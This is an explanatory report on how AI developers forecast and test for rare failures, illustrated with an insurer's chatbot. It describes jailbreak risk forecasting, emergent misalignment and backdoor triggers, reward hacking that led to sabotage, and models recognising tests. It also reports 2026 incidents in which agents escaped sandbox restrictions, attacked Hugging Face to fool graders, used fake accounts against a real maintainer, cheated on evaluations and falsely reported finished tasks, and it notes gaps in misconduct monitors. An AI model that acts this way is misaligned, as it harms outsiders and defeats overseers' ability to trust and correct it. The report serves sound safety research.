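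From these probabilities Jones and colleagues define two main measures of risk for n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, roughly the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone will happen to try. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every query has the same elicitation probability p, the aggregate risk is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. It can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.

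Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not contain them. The forecast therefore extends the trend among the worst queries in the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth.
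3. Fit a straight line to those ten points, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line here.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A user who tried that last query a few dozen times would probably see the failure.

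### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. For each query, they measured the chance that a model would reply with one particular harmful text. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest chance for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true value. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now several generations old.

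As a baseline they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, instead of a line to the top ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error was small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. The lower share of underestimates is more reassuring, because a forecast that is too low can lead a company to release a dangerous product.

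Testing for one fixed text is too narrow, because a model can give the same harmful instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts' average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half its answers.

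Another experiment is closer to the insurer's situation because nobody was attacking the model. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek more power. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst response was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The questions were synthetic and had two options each, and a model may act differently when its answers are open-ended.

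Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, which is their most important assumption. It fails if the insurer tests the chatbot on polite, well-spelled questions but its customers type in a panic from a flooded hallway. A developer can reduce the difference between test and real queries by using real past conversations, as in deployment simulation, but people's questions change over time. Real attackers also notice what works and try more of it, which the attackers in the study did not do.

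A forecast based on only ten scores depends partly on which queries happened to be in the test. The study also covered deployments only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive. A tester also has to specify the bad output before measuring how likely it is, so the method can't forecast failures that nobody has defined in advance.

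Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts to chatbots that were labeled toxic in a dataset. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested. Some of the difference may be because Jones and colleagues used machine-written queries generated from similar instructions, while real users vary much more.

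Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. One part is chance, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another comes from the shape of the tail, since the true scores may curve away from the straight line in either direction. The most troubling part arises when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks, because fitting the line more carefully cannot correct for missing queries. In one of their experiments, deliberately crafted attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one.

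They therefore suggest changing the model. During training they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and penalised the model when the forecast from the test missed the worst scores in the deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A gentler version, meant to leave the model nearly unchanged, cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

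### Cheaper ways to measure rare outputs

Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its likeliest answer, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

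Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it misbehave more often, then sampled answers from the altered version. They gave each harmful answer less weight the likelier the altered version was to write it than the original, so an answer that was 1,000 times as likely counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that direct counting needs. On a small set of harmless questions, the method also worked for estimating how often the model invents facts or agrees too much with the user.

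Angell and colleagues then had another model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A fault that depends on how the customer describes the flood is therefore quite plausible, and testers who try only one wording may get a badly misleading estimate. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which the insurer and most outside testers lack. It also relies on another model to recognise harm, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

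Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with reasonable precision would take about 10 million random samples. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) needed fewer because failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that a few values caused most of the mistakes. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Sampling more heavily where failures had appeared, and correcting for the bias, reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

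The insurer could copy this by varying the depth of the water, the room and the hours since the flood. But the search needs some failures to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure. Also, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but often can't check advice about a flooded house.

Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies can also estimate how often a rare event happens. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this by splitting the event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and one in ten of those produces a reply that is almost endless, the last event has a probability of one in 1,000. A tester needs only enough samples at each stage to measure a one-in-ten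 event. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models write excessively long replies, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts by a mathematical procedure, so they knew exactly how likely each one was. Those prompts do not resemble what people type. They say that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The insurer could use this method to learn which of two models is more prone to a fault, but not how many of its customers would encounter it.

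## Failures that testers did not know to look for

Counting clean runs, forecasting the worst query and importance sampling all require testers to say beforehand what counts as a failure. A chatbot can show a fault hundreds of times during testing and still pass if nobody has described that fault.

### Why a test needs a definition of failure

Software engineers call the rule for scoring a test its oracle. For the insurer's old claims program, the rule is easy to write because the policy states the correct payment. For the chatbot, the testers might require that it quote the right excess, promise no cover that the policy excludes, and stay polite. If a customer asks about a flooded kitchen, the chatbot might meet all three requirements but also say that it is safe to switch the electricity back on. The testers would record a pass, even though that advice could be dangerous.

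Suppose the chatbot gives this advice in one of every 50 answers about floods. A test of 3,000 flood questions would produce about 60 dangerous answers, but the testers would record no failures because their rules don't count this advice as one. By the zero-failure bound, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but that would apply only to failures their rules cover. Testing three million questions would lower the bound to one in a million, and the chatbot would still give the dangerous advice in one of every 50 answers.

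Developers mostly write their rules after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it released a version of GPT-4o in 2025 that flattered its users.

Testers can also write broader rules, such as "say nothing that could get a customer hurt". A broad rule covers cases that its writer never imagined, but the person or model applying it has to recognise, for example, that a sentence about a fuse box is dangerous. A broad rule will also raise more false alarms.

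### Training can spread a trait beyond its target

Training a model on examples of one narrow task changes weights that the model uses for everything, so what it learns can show up in unrelated conversations.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the further-trained model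 gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The researchers also trained models on variations of the examples to find the cause. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This suggests the model was learning from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

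In another variation, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing, however many questions they asked.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. If the insurer trained its chatbot on old call-centre transcripts in which staff had misled customers, the chatbot could also behave worse in conversations that have nothing to do with insurance. Nobody has shown that ordinary business records do this, and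 the experiments used only harmful examples.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes an explanation. A model learns from internet text to imitate many kinds of people. Examples of an assistant quietly harming its user fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on them strengthens that character in every conversation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Another explanation, compatible with this one, is that training more easily produces a general tendency to cause harm than one confined to a single subject.

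An Anthropic study from late 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to how companies train models. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The researchers taught a model about such tricks and trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where the tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

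Researchers then gave the model standard safety training, which used ordinary chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in chat would have passed it. One remedy was to tell the model during training that the tricks were allowed. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misconduct.

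### Models can recognise tests

Test scenarios are often slightly unrealistic. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models are getting better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated software, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test measures how it acts when it thinks it is being tested.

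The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

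In the worst case, that would make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose a model recognises 96% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never suspects a test in real use. Of 1,000 clean tests, only 40 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The zero-failure bound is then 3/40, or 7.5%, while the testers think it is 0.3%. Each additional test of the same kind would count, on average, as only one twenty-fifth of a test.

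The 96% figure does not show that this happens, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), reports that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

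The UK institute ran into the same difficulty when it compared models. After the unauthorised actions in its hacking tests in July 2026, its researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often a model tried to plant malicious code with an outsider unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 60% for Mythos 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

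Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in 32% of the exercises, but in 89% of them it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with a real target. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how their tests work respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so a test may rank two models correctly even when it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

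Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated, because the model can be wrong. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

### Tools, people and other agents

A company can test a model, an email account and a database separately, find no faults, and still get a failure when it connects them. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to a monitoring system's notifications too, and switched off security alerts. The instruction and the alerts were both sensible, and the failure came from applying one to the other.

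In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues looked for failures of this kind. They set up six AI agents, each on its own virtual computer, with email, storage, a memory that lasted between conversations and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people and sometimes other agents could write to it too. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used them, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to break them.

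The researchers describe eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, were fooled by someone impersonating the owner, and passed unsafe practices to each other. One agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

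Many of these failures depend on relationships that are absent when the model is tested alone. A tester typing into a chat window is the only user, so the model has no reason to check whether that person is entitled to make the request. The insurer's chatbot would need to check as soon as it could open customer records, because a policyholder's neighbour or former husband might write to it. Testers applying a rule such as "answer the customer's question correctly" would pass a correct answer given to the wrong person.

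The study shows that such failures can happen, but it can't show how often. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They gave the agents far more freedom than a cautious company would. The software was unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues also report five cases in which agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email.

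Some behaviour also develops only over long periods of work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting its agents work more widely inside the company.

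### When the test itself does harm

In a capability test, a model gets difficult tasks, plenty of time and fewer safeguards than the public version has. Those conditions also make the model more likely to do damage. In July 2026, two tests reached outsiders.

The larger incident happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models. The most active was a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were supposed to stay off the internet and that most were supposed to work alone. They found ways around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

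The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test material to a public page. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI took several days to realise that it was responsible for the break-in, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the attack on 20 July.

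Afterwards, OpenAI found that much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents involved already had the right answers, which they had got by cheating. But they had read that the scoring system would also check how they found each answer, and according to METR and Redwood Research, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

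In the second incident, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, it had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model.

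In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026).

The institute then replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although as they added more evidence, it became more likely to answer, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they examined often attacked in situations where the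 models said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A test that only asked these models about right and wrong would therefore have given a misleadingly good result.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

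Harm of this kind can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

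### Whether anyone could have foreseen these failures

The testers were surprised. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people* quotes the UK institute as saying that the agents' conduct was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. According to Turner and colleagues, a survey taken before Betley and colleagues published their results found that experts did not expect those results.

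But the general type of failure was often familiar. OpenAI itself notes that researchers described reward hacking a decade ago, when a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect targets instead of finishing the race. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) appeared on 22 July, days before the UK institute identified its own incident. It reported that the institute had put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, sometimes by targeting systems unrelated to the task. One model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

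OpenAI had more specific warnings. In late May a team there noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

For the July incidents, the reply that this type of failure was known seems to me the stronger argument, because the obvious precautions did not depend on predicting the details. A tester can cut off internet access, tell agents what is off limits and watch what they do without foreseeing fake accounts. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more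 than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though that estimate may benefit from hindsight because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident. The legal consequences are still unsettled, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers.

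The reply works less well for emergent misalignment. Early in 2025, even most specialists would not have thought to ask a model about ruling the world after training it to write bad code. The effect has since become public knowledge, and a developer that trains a model on narrow examples can ask it broad questions before and after that training. A failure may therefore be foreseeable for later companies even if the first could not have foreseen it.

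The reply also needs a limit, because everybody knows that a chatbot may give harmful advice, and if that were enough, every harmful answer would be foreseeable. The description has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Customers will ask about electricity after a flood" is specific enough, because the insurer's testers can turn it into a rule that the chatbot must never call wet electrics safe. They would still not know which wording produces the dangerous answer, but they would recognise it when they saw it.

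## Simulated deployment, staged release and rollback

The testers can write a rule about wet electrics only after somebody at the insurer thinks of flooded kitchens. The insurer's staff would think of more such situations if they read what customers really ask. OpenAI's deployment simulation applies this idea by having an unreleased model answer messages that people sent to an older one. Nobody receives the new answers, so they cannot hurt anyone. A company can also use staged release, giving the system to a small group first and widening access as evidence accumulates. This shows how people respond to the new system, but some of them receive its mistakes.

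### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off just after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
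4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. Those rates are the forecasts for the released model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

They tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series. A language model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out companies that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, so the sample contained nothing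 from chatbots like the insurer's.

The GPT-5.4 trial is the most convincing part, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the replay more realistic. They first looked at the real results on 21 April. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

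### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know, at a minimum, which faults will become more common. When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test set, made of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7 of the 13. The cases come from three releases and the nine kinds of harmful content that both methods cover, and they are too few to show how large the advantage is. Three of the older set's six misses concerned extremism. Every model had scored perfectly on that part of the set, so its scores could not show a change.

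The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
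| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 21 times too low. The error for emotional reliance was smaller but more worrying, because such reliance can harm people. The researchers forecast a slight fall, but the rate rose about two and a half times.

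A forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall as the replay by Williams and colleagues. The replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. The replay adds some error of its own, which is worth accepting only when the new model behaves differently from the old one, and the developer doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

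Their comparison with the older test set needs similar care. The revised GPT-5.4 forecasts beat it in 6 of 9 categories, by a margin that was barely statistically significant. The first set of forecasts, the only one the researchers finalized before the release, did not beat it significantly. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse, and they reported the corrected results.

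### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the replay differs from the live product, or because people write different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. They also compared its answers to messages from GPT-5.2's users with its answers to messages from its own users, which isolated the effect of the different messages.

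Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the software behind the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should improve, but nobody will know until new forecasts have been checked against real use.

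Rates of misbehaviour also depend on the messages a model receives. They often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions make that finding hard to interpret. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. Using recent conversations would help the insurer only up to a point, since last month's contain few questions about floods if the month was dry.

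### Looking for faults that are not on the list

Step three is meant to find the faults that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. When Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is one success with a fairly common fault, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

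For GPT-5.4 they found no new kind of misbehaviour in real conversations. They concluded that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because an auditor that does not recognise advice about a fuse box as dangerous can read it a thousand times without reporting it.

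OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how well an automated monitor detects kinds of misconduct that its instructions don't describe. The monitor reads transcripts of coding agents and rates any misconduct from 0 to 4. OpenAI's staff took transcripts that people had already labelled as level 3, or serious, deleted the description of that kind of misconduct from the monitor's instructions, and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, staff mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so most transcripts showing serious misconduct of an unlisted kind would have been among those they seldom read. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to bring unusual cases with low ratings to people's attention.

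### Agents, test awareness and outside auditors

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files and websites that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. It picked the wrong run 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

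Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious, compared with 73 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A run was serious if a reasonable user would not have expected the conduct and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching out passwords and keys, even though Astra's total was lower.

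Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which weakens one of the main objections to conventional tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the conventional tests. The advantage may be smaller for newer agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs by a mixture of models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness.

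Outside testers don't have the private conversations that this method needs. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat test correctly identified the one that would misbehave less often, where chance would give 50%. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

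A public collection like this could let a university or a regulator compare companies on the same conversations. It may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because the conversations were with ChatGPT. For the insurer, its own records of what customers have asked its staff are probably better.

### Releasing to a few people first

OpenAI does not expect simulated deployment to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss advice that harms one customer in a million. It also replays only what people wrote to the old model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. Each replay ends after a single reply. Early experiments with longer replays did not improve the forecasts much, but simulation may still miss a fault that builds up over weeks of conversation. To learn about these faults and new requests, a company has to let some people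 use the product.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a review of how engineers build AI software, describes the usual techniques for testing a new model in deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new model answers live questions, but customers see only the old model's answers. In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new model, and engineers compare its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. In an A/B test, the company gives each version to a different group of users and measures the effect on the business. The review cites an interview study whose title quotes an engineer as saying "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends choosing in advance which events will automatically trigger a system's withdrawal, such as an alert about leaked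 data or an unusual pattern of tool use.

Developers also stage a release by choosing who gets access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, which according to Mowshowitz was at first open only to users the White House had approved. Astra went through a restricted period inside the company before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Groups like these may be good at finding security problems, but few of their members will ask household safety questions, such as what to do about a wet fuse box.

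Widening access safely depends on being able to narrow it again. Rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version, may require more than restoring the old model, because a model works with data and other software that may also have changed. If the insurer restores last month's model but keeps this month's policy documents, it may create a combination that nobody has tested. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends recording every component of each version and rolling them back together. Because nobody can recall published weights, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of the most advanced models to keep theirs private until a closed release has run for long enough without substantial harm.

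### What a clean stage allows

Suppose the insurer opens its chatbot to some customers, records one million interactions and finds no failures. The zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate as high as 3 in a million, so a next stage of ten million interactions could produce about 30 failures.

The same thing happens at each later stage if each is ten times as large as the one before. Ten million clean interactions support a failure rate below 3 in ten million, so the next hundred million could again produce about 30 failures. If the insurer only doubled the number of interactions each time, it could expect at most about 6 failures in the next stage. But going from one million interactions to a billion would take ten doublings instead of three tenfold steps.

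These figures are pessimistic, since the true failure rate may be far lower. The insurer can also end the stage early. If the ten million interactions are spread over ten days and the failure rate really is 3 in a million, about three customers a day get the dangerous advice. If the insurer notices and withdraws the chatbot after three days, there are about 9 failures instead of 30.

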